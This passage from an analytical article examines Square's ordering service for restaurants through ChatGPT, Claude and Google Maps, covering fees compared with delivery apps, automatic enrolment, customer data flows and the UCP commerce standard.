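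The soup problem may have been specific to the phone assistant. The tax and scheduling problems were in the ordering profile, which ChatGPT and Claude orders also use. Customers see what the restaurant has entered, as far as the profile can represent it, so the promise on Square's seller page that they "always see what's actually in stock" is too strong.

### Orders on a busy Friday

Orders take up kitchen time, even if the listing has no extra fees. The Ohio pizza seller ran a two-for-one offer on Tuesdays, and the restaurant's profile let customers order up to 14 days ahead. The seller worried that people would order at Tuesday's price and collect the pizzas on Friday night, the busiest time of the week. senem and LaurenSQ confirmed that, at the time, sellers could turn off advance ordering but couldn't shorten the 14-day window.

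An extra order is welcome on a quiet afternoon but may cost more than it earns when there is already a queue. If the restaurant pauses online ordering to catch up, it also turns away regulars who order from its own page. Switching off only the AI assistants would let those regulars keep ordering, but few managers will look for that setting during a rush, because it is in Square Dashboard, while the quick pause button is in the app that staff use at the counter.

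This is a minor problem while few orders come from AI assistants, and some restaurants have plenty of spare capacity. Still, "no added cost" is true of Square's fees but not necessarily of running the restaurant. An owner who knows about the listing can plan for it, perhaps by ending an offer that works badly online.

### Owners who never chose online ordering

Most enrolled owners have chosen to take online orders. According to Square's setup guide, owners activate an ordering profile by creating a menu, checking a preview and clicking "Enable ordering". Square has added another place for those orders to come from.

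Some restaurants haven't created a profile themselves. According to Square's *Take orders with AI powered voice ordering*, if a restaurant signs up for the phone service without a profile, Square creates one and emails the owner. That profile also qualifies the restaurant for the ChatGPT app and Claude plugin, so an owner who only wanted help with the phone could end up taking orders through ChatGPT and Claude as well. The guide says the profile appears in web search and Order with Google, but it doesn't mention ChatGPT or Claude.

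Square's launch release doesn't mention an individual notice to the sellers it enrolled either. Square may have sent one, but if it didn't, many owners would have had to learn about the change from the trade press, Square's website or an unfamiliar label on an order.

On Square's forum, sellers have reacted most strongly to a different AI product, the assistant in Square Dashboard. In the thread *Opt Out of AI Updates*, an author who sells ebooks objected that there was no way to turn the assistant off, and several other sellers said they would leave Square or were considering it. Another seller defended the assistant and said many people used it every day. Square's product manager replied that the AI did nothing until someone asked it a question, so the only things to switch off were a button and a text box.

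That defence wouldn't work for Order by Cash App, which can send a restaurant orders without the owner doing anything. Square did provide a switch this time, but one objection from the thread still applies: "We want to opt in if we need it". The thread has few participants, and people who like a feature rarely start threads about it, so it doesn't show what most restaurants think.

On balance, automatic enrolment is reasonable for a restaurant that turned on online ordering itself, because the new orders use the menu, prices and hours the owner chose. Enrolment is much harder to justify where Square created the profile for another purpose. Square could fix most of this by emailing every owner a preview of the menu and a link to the switch before the listing goes live. That would take the owner a minute and wouldn't require any engineers.

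### Delivery apps that didn't ask

Restaurants have reason to be wary of listings they didn't request. Several delivery companies used to list restaurants that had never signed up, often with menus copied from the internet. The company might phone in a customer's order or send a courier to buy the food. The menu could be years out of date, and customers often blamed the restaurant when a dish was unavailable or arrived cold.

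In December 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission and the Illinois attorney general accused Grubhub of listing up to 325,000 restaurants without their permission. Grubhub agreed to pay $25 million to settle this and other allegations, and to list restaurants only with their consent.

California had already banned the practice in its Fair Food Delivery Act of 2020, which took effect in January 2021. As enacted, the act prohibits a food delivery platform from arranging the delivery of a restaurant's food without first obtaining an agreement that expressly authorises the platform to take orders and deliver the meals. Legislators have since amended this part of the state's code, including with rules on prices and tips, so a restaurant with a dispute would need to check the current wording.

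A Square seller is in a much better position than those restaurants were. The seller has a contract with Square, sets the menu and prices, and receives orders in the restaurant's own system, so no courier has to order in person with a company card and an outdated printed menu. A seller who dislikes the arrangement can opt out through a setting instead of writing to a company they have never dealt with.

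The California act probably doesn't prevent Square from enrolling sellers automatically. Its original definition of a food delivery platform covers businesses that both pass orders to several restaurants and arrange the delivery, so it seems to leave out orders that customers collect themselves. For deliveries, the answer would depend on whether a restaurant that agreed to take online orders through Square has "expressly" authorised orders that begin in ChatGPT. Square has a good argument that the restaurant has, because those orders still go through the profile covered by their agreement. The owner's best reply is that they agreed to an ordering page before anyone had mentioned a chatbot.

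## What "no marketplace commission" covers

Square promises not to charge a marketplace commission, which is one of several charges a restaurant can face on a takeaway order. The restaurant still pays to process the payment, and may also pay for a courier or for customers' rewards. On a $40 pickup order, a restaurant on Square's free plan pays 78 cents less than it would on DoorDash. On a delivery order, it could save about $10 or pay more than it would on DoorDash's cheapest plan, depending mainly on who pays the courier.

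### Commission and the other costs of an order

A marketplace commission pays a platform for bringing in the customer. A processing fee, usually a percentage plus a fixed amount, covers handling the card or wallet payment, and courier charges cover delivery. Restaurants may also pay for a monthly software subscription, advertising to appear higher in an app, and rewards that customers spend on later orders.

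Delivery companies bundle these costs in different ways, so their headline rates are hard to compare. DoorDash tells restaurants that its commission covers their listing and marketing, the couriers, customer support and card processing, so a restaurant that pays DoorDash 15% doesn't pay a separate card fee. Grubhub charges separately for marketing (5%, 15% or 20%), delivery by its own drivers (10%) and processing, according to Food On Demand.

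Square's plans cost $0, $49 or $149 a month, according to NerdWallet. The online processing fee is 3.3% plus 30 cents on the free plan and 2.9% plus 30 cents on both paid plans. The difference is 40 cents on every $100, so a restaurant would need $12,250 a month in online sales for the lower rate alone to cover the $49 subscription.

### What Square promised

Square says on its seller page that it bills AI orders at the restaurant's "existing Square online processing rate" and adds no platform fee for being discoverable. In the launch release, which The Green Sheet carried, Square says it charges no "additional marketplace commissions" on these orders. Square's fee schedule doesn't list a commission for ordinary online orders, so "additional" probably doesn't mean that another commission already applies. An order from ChatGPT therefore appears to cost the restaurant the same as an order from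 its own Square ordering page.

For an owner who already uses that page, the price is nothing new. It looks attractive next to a delivery app's, a comparison Square makes in the release. But other companies also offer ordering without commission. DoorDash charges only a processing fee for its separate Online Ordering product. The start-up Bites launched restaurant ordering inside ChatGPT in April 2026 and advertised it as having no fees, according to PYMNTS's *Welcome to Vibe Ordering, ChatGPT Is Taking Your Order Now*.

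The "existing" rate also varies between restaurants. Businesses with more than $250,000 in annual sales can ask Square for custom rates. Afterpay, Block's instalment service, costs sellers 6% plus 30 cents on every plan, or $2.70 on a $40 order. The fee could therefore be higher than usual if the payment page offers Afterpay and the diner chooses it.

### A $40 pickup order

Square's processing fee of 3.3% plus 30 cents comes to $1.62 on a $40 order. A 15% commission on the same order would be $6, and a 30% commission would be $12. Those are delivery rates, and delivery apps charge much less when customers collect the food themselves, so Square's price advantage is smaller on pickup orders.

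| Where the customer orders | Rate for pickup | Cost to the restaurant on $40 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT or Claude, Square Free plan | 3.3% + 30¢ | $1.62 |
| ChatGPT or Claude, Square Plus or Premium | 2.9% + 30¢ | $1.46 |
| DoorDash | 6% | $2.40 |
| Uber Eats, with in-store prices | 7% | $2.80 |
| Uber Eats, other prices | 10% | $4.00 |
| Grubhub | 5%, 15% or 20%, plus processing | $2.00, $6.00 or $8.00, plus processing |

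DoorDash gives the 6% rate only to restaurants whose pickup prices on the app match their in-store prices. Uber Eats has a similar condition for its 7% rate, which was 6% until March 2026, according to Restaurant Dive.

The gap between Square and DoorDash is often smaller than 78 cents because Square charges its fee on the whole payment, including tax and tip, while DoorDash charges its commission on the subtotal. With 8% sales tax and a 15% tip, the payment rises to $49.20 and Square's fee to $1.92, which narrows the gap to 48 cents.

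Square costs the seller more than DoorDash on very small orders. With its fixed 30-cent fee, Square charges about 47 cents on a $5 coffee, while DoorDash charges 30 cents. The two charges are equal on an order of $11.11 before tax and tip. The falafel sandwich and lemonade from goose's example, at $14.98, would cost the restaurant 79 cents through Square and 90 cents through DoorDash. A coffee shop that mostly sells single drinks for pickup has little to gain from the absence of a commission.

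### A $40 delivery order

Delivery is harder to compare because Square's fee doesn't include a courier. A restaurant can use its own driver or have Square send one from a delivery company. Square's *On-Demand Delivery Pricing Policy* (2026) lists a DoorDash courier at $6.99 within five miles, plus $1 for each further mile up to ten. The charge starts at $8.99 in California and $9.98 in New York City. Outside California, an Uber courier costs $4.20 plus 75 cents per kilometre. Square dropped its $1.50 dispatch fee for each of these deliveries in February 2025 (Square, 2025).

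The restaurant decides whether to pass the courier charge on to the customer. The next table uses the $6.99 charge and Square's free plan.

| Arrangement | Cost to the restaurant on $40 |
|---|---|
| Square, customer pays the courier charge | $1.62 |
| Square, restaurant pays the courier charge | $8.61 |
| DoorDash Basic, 15% | $6.00 |
| DoorDash Plus, 25% | $10.00 |
| DoorDash Premier, 30% | $12.00 |
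| Uber Eats Lite, 20% | $8.00 |
| Uber Eats Plus, 25%, or 30% for Uber One members | $10.00 or $12.00 |
| Uber Eats Premium, 30% | $12.00 |

If the customer pays for the courier, the restaurant saves between $4.38 and $10.38 compared with DoorDash. Square's percentage probably also applies to the delivery charge, which would add about 23 cents. The customer may not like paying $6.99 for delivery on a $40 meal. DoorDash's customers pay delivery fees too, but the fees are lower when the restaurant is on a more expensive plan.

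If the restaurant pays for the courier, it spends $2.61 more than it would on DoorDash's Basic plan. The courier charge doesn't depend on order size, so Square becomes the better deal as the order grows. The restaurant breaks even against a 30% commission on an order of about $27, against 25% at about $34, and against 15% at about $62. These thresholds are much higher in New York City, where the courier alone costs $9.98.

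Restaurant Business' *Uber Eats is raising delivery fees for some restaurants* reported that members of Uber One, the company's subscription for diners, make up 60% to 70% of its bookings. So a restaurant on the Uber Eats Plus plan with a typical mix of customers would pay an average of about 28%, or a little over $11 on a $40 order.

### Whether the 1% rate applies

Block charges restaurants a much lower processing fee of 1%, or 40 cents on a $40 order, for some orders in Neighborhoods, its ordering network inside Cash App. Since the service in ChatGPT and Claude is called Order by Cash App, an owner might reasonably expect the same rate there.

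Orders placed through ChatGPT or Claude probably won't qualify for the 1% fee. Square's *Understand Neighborhoods fees and payments* limits that fee to orders that customers place directly in Cash App and that have Cash App as their source in Square Dashboard. Orders placed on the restaurant's web ordering profile are charged the standard online rate, even when the customer pays with Cash App. Chat orders usually end on a web page too, and Square's statement that AI orders cost the "existing" online rate is consistent with that rule.

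Square hasn't settled whether it records a chat order as coming from Cash App or from the AI assistant if the payment link opens the Cash App application. This might happen on a phone, as goose's documentation describes a link to complete payment "through Cash App". The fee differs by $1.22 on a $40 order, so an owner in Neighborhoods should check the source and the fee on the first few chat orders. Until then, it is safer to budget for 3.3% plus 30 cents.

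### Local Cash and who pays for it

Neighborhoods also gives customers rewards called Local Cash. Customers who follow a business earn 10% of their subtotal, up to $10 per order, and can spend the rewards at any participating business.

Whether a chat order earns this reward is less clear than whether it gets the 1% fee. Under Square's seller terms, customers who have signed up for Neighborhoods can earn rewards in person or, where available, through the restaurant's online ordering profile "on Cash App". Elsewhere in the terms, Square describes the profile as available both online and in the Cash App application. An order that starts in Claude and ends on that profile could qualify, though the terms predate the Claude plugin. A diner who has never signed up for Neighborhoods or followed the restaurant wouldn't earn anything either way.

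Customers probably can't spend the rewards on a chat order. The terms allow them to redeem Local Cash only on purchases in the Cash App mobile app. Square has since added redemption at the counter, where staff scan a code from the customer's phone, but Square doesn't describe a way to redeem rewards through an AI assistant.

Square also gives conflicting accounts of who pays for rewards. Its current marketing page, *Grow your business with Local Cash*, says that Cash App pays and the restaurant receives the full value of any reward a customer redeems. But *How Neighborhoods works at your business* says only that Square "initially" funds the rewards and that the terms may change. According to Square's guide to fees, the restaurant pays when customers redeem rewards there after the introductory offer ends. The seller terms set 15 March 2026 as the earliest date for that switch.

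Most likely, Block now pays for the rewards under an offer it can end, and the older terms describe what would happen afterwards. Those terms limit a restaurant's cost to the rewards customers earned there in the same month. If a cafe's customers earned $200 in Local Cash and people redeemed $260 at the cafe that month, Block would refund $60 and the cafe would pay $200.

Such a change could cancel out the savings on fees. A restaurant that paid 1% for processing and funded a $4 reward would spend $4.40 on a $40 order, which is more than DoorDash's pickup commission, though the reward might bring the customer back. An owner who disliked the new terms couldn't leave entirely through Square Dashboard, which only lets them stop new customers from signing up. They would have to ask Square Support to fully remove the business.

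### What an order is worth to the restaurant

A low fee increases profit only if the restaurant would otherwise have paid a higher one, or if the order wouldn't have existed at all. A customer who always ordered from the restaurant's website and now orders through ChatGPT adds nothing. The average gain from a chat order depends on where the orders come from:

G = n(M − F) + m(C − F) + s(W − F)

n is the share of chat orders that are new, m is the share that moved from a delivery marketplace, and s is the share that moved from the restaurant's own site. The three shares add up to 1. M is the money left from an order after paying for ingredients, packaging and any extra labour, but before channel fees. F is what it costs the restaurant to take the order through the chat, C is what the marketplace would have charged, and W is what it would have cost the restaurant to take the order through its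 own site.

Suppose a $40 order leaves $16 after ingredients, packaging and labour, and that 20% of chat orders are new, 30% moved from DoorDash and 50% moved from the restaurant's own Square page. These numbers are assumptions, and Square hasn't published the real mix. For delivery, the example uses DoorDash's 25% plan and the $6.99 courier charge. Another assumption is that the restaurant's own site handles couriers the same way.

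| Where the order came from | Pickup | Delivery, customer pays courier | Delivery, restaurant pays courier |
|---|---|---|---|
| New order | $14.38 | $14.38 | $7.39 |
| Moved from DoorDash | $0.78 | $8.38 | $1.39 |
| Moved from the restaurant's own site | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Average with the assumed mix | $3.11 | $5.39 | About $1.90 |

For pickup, new orders are only a fifth of the total but produce more than 90% of the gain. If none of the orders were new, and 40% came from DoorDash and 60% from the restaurant's own site, the average gain would fall to 31 cents. The ChatGPT app's value to a restaurant therefore depends much more on finding new customers than on the commission.

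A restaurant could earn less from some chat orders than it would have at the counter. On Square's free plan, a $40 card payment at the counter costs the restaurant 2.6% plus 15 cents, or $1.19. If the customer orders the same meal through Claude, the fee is 43 cents higher.

Restaurants may also save less than the table shows on orders that move from a delivery app, because many charge more on the apps. If a restaurant lists its $40 meal at $46 on DoorDash, it keeps $34.50 after a 25% commission. It keeps $38.38 from a $40 ChatGPT order if the customer pays for the courier, so it gains $3.88 instead of $8.38.

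An owner can't get the shares n, m and s from Square's reports. The source tag identifies an order from an AI assistant, but doesn't show what the customer would have done without one. Comparing names or email addresses with those on earlier orders would help a little, as would asking a few customers when they collect their food.

### What commissions pay for

Like other delivery companies, DoorDash argues that restaurants should consider what they would earn without it. It tells owners that many of its orders come from people who wouldn't otherwise have found the restaurant, so the choice is often "delivery margin vs. no order at all". This holds for new orders. In the example above, a new delivery order leaves the restaurant $6 after DoorDash's 25% commission. The same order through Square leaves $14.38 if the customer pays for the courier. DoorDash would need to bring about 2.4 times as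 many new orders to be worth as much, and with its large customer base it may well bring many times more than a new app inside ChatGPT.

On another version of its pricing page, DoorDash gives examples of restaurants that gained customers this way. New customers placed 64% of DoorDash orders at Dulan's on Crenshaw in Los Angeles and 44% at Daru. DoorDash chose these examples for its marketing, and an order from a new customer isn't always an extra sale.

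The difference between 64% and 44% new customers can decide whether a restaurant gains or loses money on DoorDash, which explains how two owners can reach opposite conclusions about the same commission. For the same $40 order on the 25% plan, the worst case is that all the other customers would have ordered from the restaurant's own Square page and paid for any courier themselves. DoorDash then adds $6 for each order from a new customer and costs the restaurant $8.38 for every other order. With 64% new customers, the restaurant gains an average of 82 cents per order. With 44%, it loses $2.05. The break-even point is about 58%. Many returning customers would never have ordered directly, so the real result should be better.

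Commissions also pay for a restaurant's visibility in the app. On Uber Eats, restaurants on the Lite plan pay 20% and appear only when a customer searches for them by name. Better visibility requires a more expensive plan. During a new restaurant's first six months on DoorDash's Premier plan, DoorDash refunds the commission for any month with fewer than 20 orders, provided the restaurant keeps to its opening hours and rarely cancels orders. Square doesn't promise any number of orders from ChatGPT or Claude.

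Delivery accounts for only part of a marketplace's commission. Uber Eats charges 15%, or $6 on a $40 order, even when the restaurant delivers the food itself. Grubhub charges 10% for delivery and, on its upper plans, 15% or 20% for marketing, so restaurants on those plans pay mostly to reach customers.

Restaurant owners and their advisers dispute that the price is fair. Jodi Bernhard runs Figure 8, a company that advises restaurants on takeaway and delivery. She told Restaurant Business that it was very hard to see how Uber's 2026 fee increase benefited restaurants, and that investing in its own platform was Uber's cost of doing business. Uber responded that its operating costs had risen while its fees had stayed stable for years.

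### What Block gains

Block can forgo a commission because it makes money whenever a restaurant processes a payment through Square. It collects $1.62 on the $40 order, and some of that goes to banks and card networks. PYMNTS's *Block Targets Traditional Card Users With Expanded Rewards Program* puts card fees at up to 3%. At 3%, those fees would be $1.20, leaving Block 42 cents.

Block's interests only partly match the restaurant's. Block earns the same $1.62 fee whether an order is new or moved from DoorDash. In the example, a new pickup order is worth $14.38 to the restaurant, but a moved one is worth only 78 cents. Block could therefore call the integrations a success because payment volume had grown, even if most restaurants had barely noticed a difference in profit.

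Block also gains if diners get used to paying with Cash App. A payment from a Cash App balance doesn't need to go through a card network, so Block can keep more of the fee or give some of it away. In Neighborhoods, for example, Block offers the restaurant a 1% rate and the customer a 10% reward, both of which encourage people to order in Cash App. Jack Dorsey, Block's chief executive, said at the launch of Neighborhoods that sellers were increasingly frustrated with card fees "for the value that they get back from it".

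Order by Cash App shows the Cash App name to people who may never have used the payments app. If those customers later join Neighborhoods, Block gains data as well as payments. Under the seller terms, Block can combine their names, email addresses, payment methods and order histories from different restaurants and use them for targeted promotions across Square and Cash App. Delivery apps that keep customer data to themselves leave restaurants dependent on them. Neighborhoods gives restaurants more ways to contact their customers, but Block can also use its data on those customers to promote nearby competitors.

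Block is working with delivery apps rather than trying to drive restaurants off them. In April 2026, Block (2026) announced a wider partnership with Uber that included a direct connection between Square and Uber Eats and the launch of Cash App Pay with Uber in the United States. Block can benefit from both direct orders and marketplace orders.

### How long the promise lasts

Square describes its pricing in the present tense, without giving an end date or guaranteeing the price for any period. It made a similar promise of "no added cost" when it extended the service to Google Maps in August 2026, again without saying for how long.

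Square's written terms for related services allow it to raise courier prices after giving written notice. It can also change or end discounted Neighborhoods fees at any time, though it promises reasonable advance notice if a restaurant's fees go up. Square could charge more for chat orders without breaking its promise about them by raising the online processing rate for everyone. An increase of half a percentage point would add 20 cents to a $40 order.

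Once restaurants depend on a channel, they may have to accept higher fees. Stella Dennig, co-owner of Daytrip Counter in Oakland, learned on a Friday about an Uber Eats fee increase due the following Wednesday. Her restaurant had a custom rate, and she estimated that an extra 3% would cost about $30,000 a year, which could equal its entire profit in some years. She felt unable to leave Uber Eats because the restaurant needed delivery to survive.

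Restaurants are in a much stronger position with Square's AI orders for now. They can switch the feature off and lose very little, and Square needs a good selection of restaurants to make the service useful. Square has also removed fees before, including the dispatch charge. The risk would grow if AI assistants became a major source of orders, because switching the feature off would then mean losing regular customers.

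### What AI companies could charge

Square's promise covers only "platform fees from Square". It doesn't bind OpenAI or Anthropic, and Square's seller page doesn't mention charges from either company.

OpenAI has already experimented with charging sellers. In January 2026, TBPN Digest's *ChatGPT launches 4% checkout fee and $60 CPM ads* (2026) reported that merchants using the e-commerce platform Shopify would pay OpenAI 4% on purchases in ChatGPT's own checkout, on top of processing fees, for a total of about 7%. On a $40 restaurant order, a 4% fee would be $1.60. That would almost double what the restaurant pays through Square and make the order cost it more than a DoorDash pickup order.

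That fee belonged to a checkout that OpenAI abandoned in March, and it doesn't appear to apply to Square's restaurants. When a diner pays on the restaurant's ordering page, OpenAI never handles the money, so it can't deduct a share. It could still charge Block for each order or for access to ChatGPT's users. Block would then have to absorb the cost or pass it on, and a separate fee for AI orders would break its promise to restaurants. If Block ever adopted the ChatGPT payment sheet, which OpenAI is testing with selected marketplaces, OpenAI could collect a percentage fee more easily.

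Advertising is another way to charge restaurants for customers, and it doesn't require OpenAI to handle the payment. The same report gave a price of $60 per thousand views for ads in ChatGPT, or 6 cents per view. If one in every 100 people who saw a restaurant's ad placed an order, the restaurant would spend $6 on advertising per order, the same as a 15% commission on a $40 order. If only one in 200 did, it would spend $12, the same as a 30% commission.

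Ad prices may have changed since January, and restaurants can choose not to advertise. But if competitors buy ads and customers start responding to them, an owner may feel they have little choice. The early advertisers in the report received only counts of views and clicks, so a restaurant in their position would have struggled to tell whether its $6 had brought in a new customer or one who would have ordered anyway.

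## Square's position between restaurants and AI companies

Square earns money from orders placed in ChatGPT or Claude, while restaurants cook the food and AI companies run the assistants. In its launch release, Square (2026) says it is building "the connective layer". A restaurant connects to Square once, and Square connects to each AI company. This saves a lot of engineering, but it also puts Block, Square's parent company, between restaurants and some of their customers.

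### 5,000 links or 1,005

Suppose 1,000 restaurants want to take orders through five AI assistants. Linking every restaurant directly to every assistant would require 1,000 × 5 = 5,000 links. If they all use one intermediary, each restaurant and each assistant needs only one link, for a total of 1,000 + 5 = 1,005. Adding a sixth assistant would require another 1,000 direct links, but only one more link with the intermediary.

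Square's position is better still because its restaurants already keep their menus and orders in its system, so it only has to build the five links to the assistants. Handa (2026) likewise writes in *Universal Commerce Protocol*, a set of Google slides, that one-off connections "do not scale". Gharib, of the payments company Stripe, estimates in *Introducing the Agentic Commerce Suite* that adding each AI agent can take a business up to six months. Stripe sells a way to avoid that work.

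The saving is partly hypothetical, since a small cafe wouldn't build its own links to the assistants. Square gives it access to them. Large chains can choose to build their own links. The salad chain Sweetgreen has its own ordering in ChatGPT and Claude, where customers put a meal together in the chat and then pay in Sweetgreen's app, according to PYMNTS's *Sweetgreen Lets AI Take the Order but Keeps the Checkout* (2026).

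The count also doesn't reflect how much the work differs from link to link. Claude's version of Order by Cash App has seven tools and probably ends with a payment link. Amazon's *Food Ordering SPI* describes a quite different interface for Alexa+, the company's AI voice assistant. It has 18 operations, including fetching the customer's saved addresses, previewing the bill and submitting the purchase. Amazon warns developers that submitting twice may create duplicate orders. A company with a working Claude connector would still have to build much of this. OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon also set their own rules for outside services and can change them, so each link needs maintenance.

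A shared link can also fail for everyone at once. If Square's server went down, all 1,000 restaurants would stop receiving orders from all five assistants, whereas a fault in a direct link would affect only one restaurant's orders from one assistant.

### What kind of intermediary Square is

Square's new service has something in common with each of the delivery marketplaces, payment processors and search engines that restaurants already deal with. The table compares them in their usual form. The seller of record is the business that legally makes the sale and is responsible for it.

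| Intermediary | Who sets menu prices | Seller of record | Who holds the customer's account | Who decides what the customer sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order by Cash App | Restaurant | Restaurant | Cash App, if the diner has an account | Square's search and the AI assistant |
| Delivery marketplace | Restaurant, under the marketplace's terms | Usually the restaurant | Marketplace | Marketplace |
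| Payment processor | Restaurant | Restaurant | Usually the restaurant, if anyone | Nobody, as the customer has already chosen |
| Search engine | Restaurant | None, as it only refers the customer | Search engine | Search engine |

Square charges like a payment processor, and the restaurant sets the prices and remains the legal seller. But Square is closer to DoorDash than to a typical processor in two respects: it influences which restaurants a customer sees, and it owns an app that stores the customer's card and past orders.

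Square is a weaker intermediary than DoorDash, though. DoorDash controls its app from the first search to the payment, while Square depends on ChatGPT or Claude to call its tools. Square is therefore less able to bring in customers or to pressure restaurants, which lose little by leaving.

A restaurant can use Square in several of these roles on the same day. Square may process a card at the counter, pass on an order from Claude, and bring in another from Uber Eats through the connection Block announced in April. The Uber Eats order still carries Uber's commission, so an owner can't tell what an order costs just from seeing that it came through Square.

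### What each company learns from a lunch order

A woman might tell Claude that her doctor wants her to eat less salt and ask for lunch near her office before a 1 p.m. meeting. Claude would find four restaurants and read two of their menus. She would then choose a grain bowl and pay through the link.

Anthropic's systems handle the whole conversation, including the remark about her doctor. Square's server receives whatever Claude puts in the tool calls, probably a location, a description of the food, the two menu requests and the contents of the cart. Claude doesn't need to mention the doctor, but Square's search accepts loose descriptions of what someone wants, so the description could easily include "low-salt". Square can see the cart even if she never pays.

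On the payment page, Cash App receives her payment method and, if she is logged in, her identity. The restaurant receives an order for a grain bowl, tagged with its source and normally with a pickup name. The restaurant isn't told about the salt unless she adds a note. The other three restaurants aren't told that Claude considered them.

Anthropic may not learn whether the customer bought the bowl, since none of the seven tools appears to report a completed payment to Claude. Block therefore knows the most about her purchase, although Anthropic has the most information about what she wanted.

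Square and Cash App are both parts of Block, so the separation between them matters less than their names suggest. If a customer has joined Neighborhoods, Block can combine her orders from different restaurants. It could see that she buys a grain bowl from one restaurant on Tuesdays and tacos from a competitor on Fridays, while each restaurant sees only its own orders.

The amount of customer information shared also depends on the assistant. Before Alexa+ can preview a food order, Amazon requires permission to read the customer's full name, email address, mobile number and device address. A company that connects to Alexa+ may therefore receive contact details that customers using a chat assistant don't enter until the payment page.

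### Whether the restaurant keeps the customer

Companies that promote AI ordering promise restaurants that they won't lose their customers. Google, for example, tells restaurants that they will keep "all of your customer data and relationships" when they take orders under the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), an open standard for shopping through AI assistants. It also says that its standard privacy practices still apply to the interaction, so a restaurant can own the record of a sale while Google handles the conversation that led to it under Google's policy.

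The promise is true of the sale itself, since the restaurant is the seller of record and also handles complaints and refunds. Whether the restaurant can contact the customer afterwards is less certain, because Square's launch release doesn't promise owners the customer's email address or permission to send offers.

Restaurants have the most to lose on the next order. Digital Transactions' *Square, Toast Jump into AI-Boosted Google Maps* (2026) reports that when a logged-in customer orders through Google Maps, Square uses the card on file in their Cash App account. That makes a second order easy at the same restaurant or any other that Square serves. Neighborhoods adds to the effect by offering reordering and rewards inside Cash App. A customer who stops going to one cafe can still use Cash App regularly.

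Sweetgreen avoids some of this by keeping the checkout in its own app. An independent cafe usually has no app, and a delivery marketplace would also keep the customer's account. Square's arrangement may be an improvement for the cafe, especially if customers follow the cafe in Neighborhoods and agree to receive offers.

Owners can test the promise by asking whether they could still write to last month's ChatGPT customers if they left Square. Without contact details and permission to use them, owners would keep the revenue from those orders but have no way to reach the people who placed them.

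### Ordering from Google Maps

Google Maps has 2 billion monthly users, and Google introduced Ask Maps in March 2026, according to Food On Demand (2026). Food ordering in Ask Maps started on 6 August in the United States, with Square and the rival POS company Toast as the first partners.

Daniel (2026), in *Ask Maps gets more helpful with food ordering and more*, gives the example of someone who wants to pick up spicy pad kee mao with seafood on the way home. Ask Maps looks for open restaurants along the route that serve it, and can account for the person's saved places and dietary needs. Once the person chooses a restaurant, Ask Maps can put the dish in the cart for review.

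Google therefore has information that Square doesn't, such as the diner's route home. It can also find a restaurant without the diner installing a Square app, at least in the process Google describes. The need to install the app is one of the main obstacles to restaurants being found in ChatGPT and Claude.

Square promised "no added setup" in its August release, but restaurant owners need a second account, with Google, and have to complete the Google Business Profile and Order with Google steps before their single connection to Square works in Maps.

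Customers can pay with a card, Google Pay, Apple Pay, a Cash App balance or a gift card, and they can redeem coupons, according to Digital Transactions.

Square tells owners who want to preview the process to select Order by Cash App "from the pickup and delivery options", which suggests that it can appear beside other ways to order from the same restaurant. Uber Eats is also due to join Ask Maps, where customers will pay in the Uber Eats app. If both options appear for one restaurant, the customer's choice could determine whether the restaurant pays a marketplace commission, though the customer has no particular reason to care about that.

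In September, Square added a connection to Apple Business. Fast Casual's *Square integrates Apple Business to boost restaurant visibility on Apple Maps* (2026) reports that sellers in eight countries can use Square Dashboard to manage how they appear in Apple Maps, Siri AI and other Apple apps. Square sends Apple their hours, addresses and phone numbers, and sellers can add links for ordering. This listing with links does less than the ordering service in Ask Maps.

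### Alexa+, shops and appointments

Square's work with Amazon has been slower to appear. The companies first planned to bring beauty and wellness appointments to Alexa+, and PPC Land reported that the launch would be in 2026. In its July release, Square referred more generally to bringing "sellers" into Alexa+. In late November 2026, Square's seller page still listed only ChatGPT, Claude and Ask Maps.

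Square hasn't set a date for adding shops and appointment-based businesses to the other assistants either. Booking a haircut requires a free chair and a particular stylist at a particular time, so Square can't simply reuse the tools it built for menus and carts.

Square may not have to build food ordering from scratch. Amazon offers developers a ready-made interface for food ordering and several other categories, and a toolkit for companies that already run an MCP server, as Square does. Neither company has said which one Square is using.

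### What UCP specifies

Google introduced UCP in January 2026. Like MCP, it lets software from different companies work together. MCP can connect an assistant to any kind of tool, while UCP defines the steps of a purchase. Its main functions, called capabilities, are searching a catalogue, filling a cart, checking out, tracking an order and linking a customer's accounts. An assistant can use UCP over MCP.

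According to the Universal Commerce Protocol documentation, a transaction starts with two machine-readable profiles:

1. The business publishes a profile at a standard place on its website, listing the capabilities and payment methods it supports.
2. The assistant sends a link to its own profile with each request.
3. The business's server keeps only the capabilities that appear in both profiles, and picks the newest version that both support.
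4. It drops any optional extra, such as discount codes, if the two sides don't share a capability that the extra depends on.

If a restaurant supports search, carts and checkout but the assistant supports only search and carts, the assistant can prepare the order, but the customer has to pay on the restaurant's own page. Order by Cash App appears to use the same checkout hand-off now. If the assistant later adds checkout in a version the restaurant supports, the customer could pay in the chat without anyone building a new integration.

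UCP divides the work between a platform (such as an AI assistant), a business, a payment processor and a "credential provider", which stores the customer's payment details and addresses. Block could fill three of these roles. Square could run the restaurant's side and process the payment, and Cash App could be the credential provider. This is an inference from the definitions, but it helps explain why Block would want to help write the standard.

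### The food version

A meal order needs details that a suitcase order doesn't. The Universal Commerce Protocol site shows a sample order from a Thai restaurant for a $7.50 duck dish with rice added for $1.50, and a $6.50 salmon curry. The customer asks for the duck extra spicy and leaves a gate code for the courier. The total is $26.90, including $2.99 for delivery, $1.41 in tax and a $7 tip.

The format could prevent some mistakes in chat orders. It records a change to a dish separately from the dish, and gives an earliest and latest delivery time, which goose's sample menu lacked. It wouldn't help someone with an allergy much, because the sample has a free-text note for a dish but no field for allergens.

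Square and Google are developing the food version of UCP with some of Square's competitors. In July, UCP's governing body set up a Food Technical Council whose first members were Block, DoorDash, Google, Toast and Uber Eats, according to Search Engine Journal's *UCP Releases Spec Update With Schema Changes*. No restaurants were among these first members, all of which sell or carry restaurant orders.

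UCP's August specification only prepared for food orders, for example by adding a standard way to look up a shop's location and hours. The project's published plans cover finding restaurants and menus, changing dishes, tipping and delivery notes, but Universal Commerce Protocol's *Roadmap* says they are not a commitment to deliver particular features. Google has a waiting list for restaurants that want to use UCP. Ordering in Ask Maps began before UCP's food version was ready, so the success or failure of Ask Maps ordering won't yet show much about the standard.

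Square also says it takes part in the commerce working group of the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body that looks after MCP and goose, and in the Web Payments Working Group of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes standards for paying in a web browser. Square hasn't described what it contributes to either group.

### Do open standards make restaurants less dependent?

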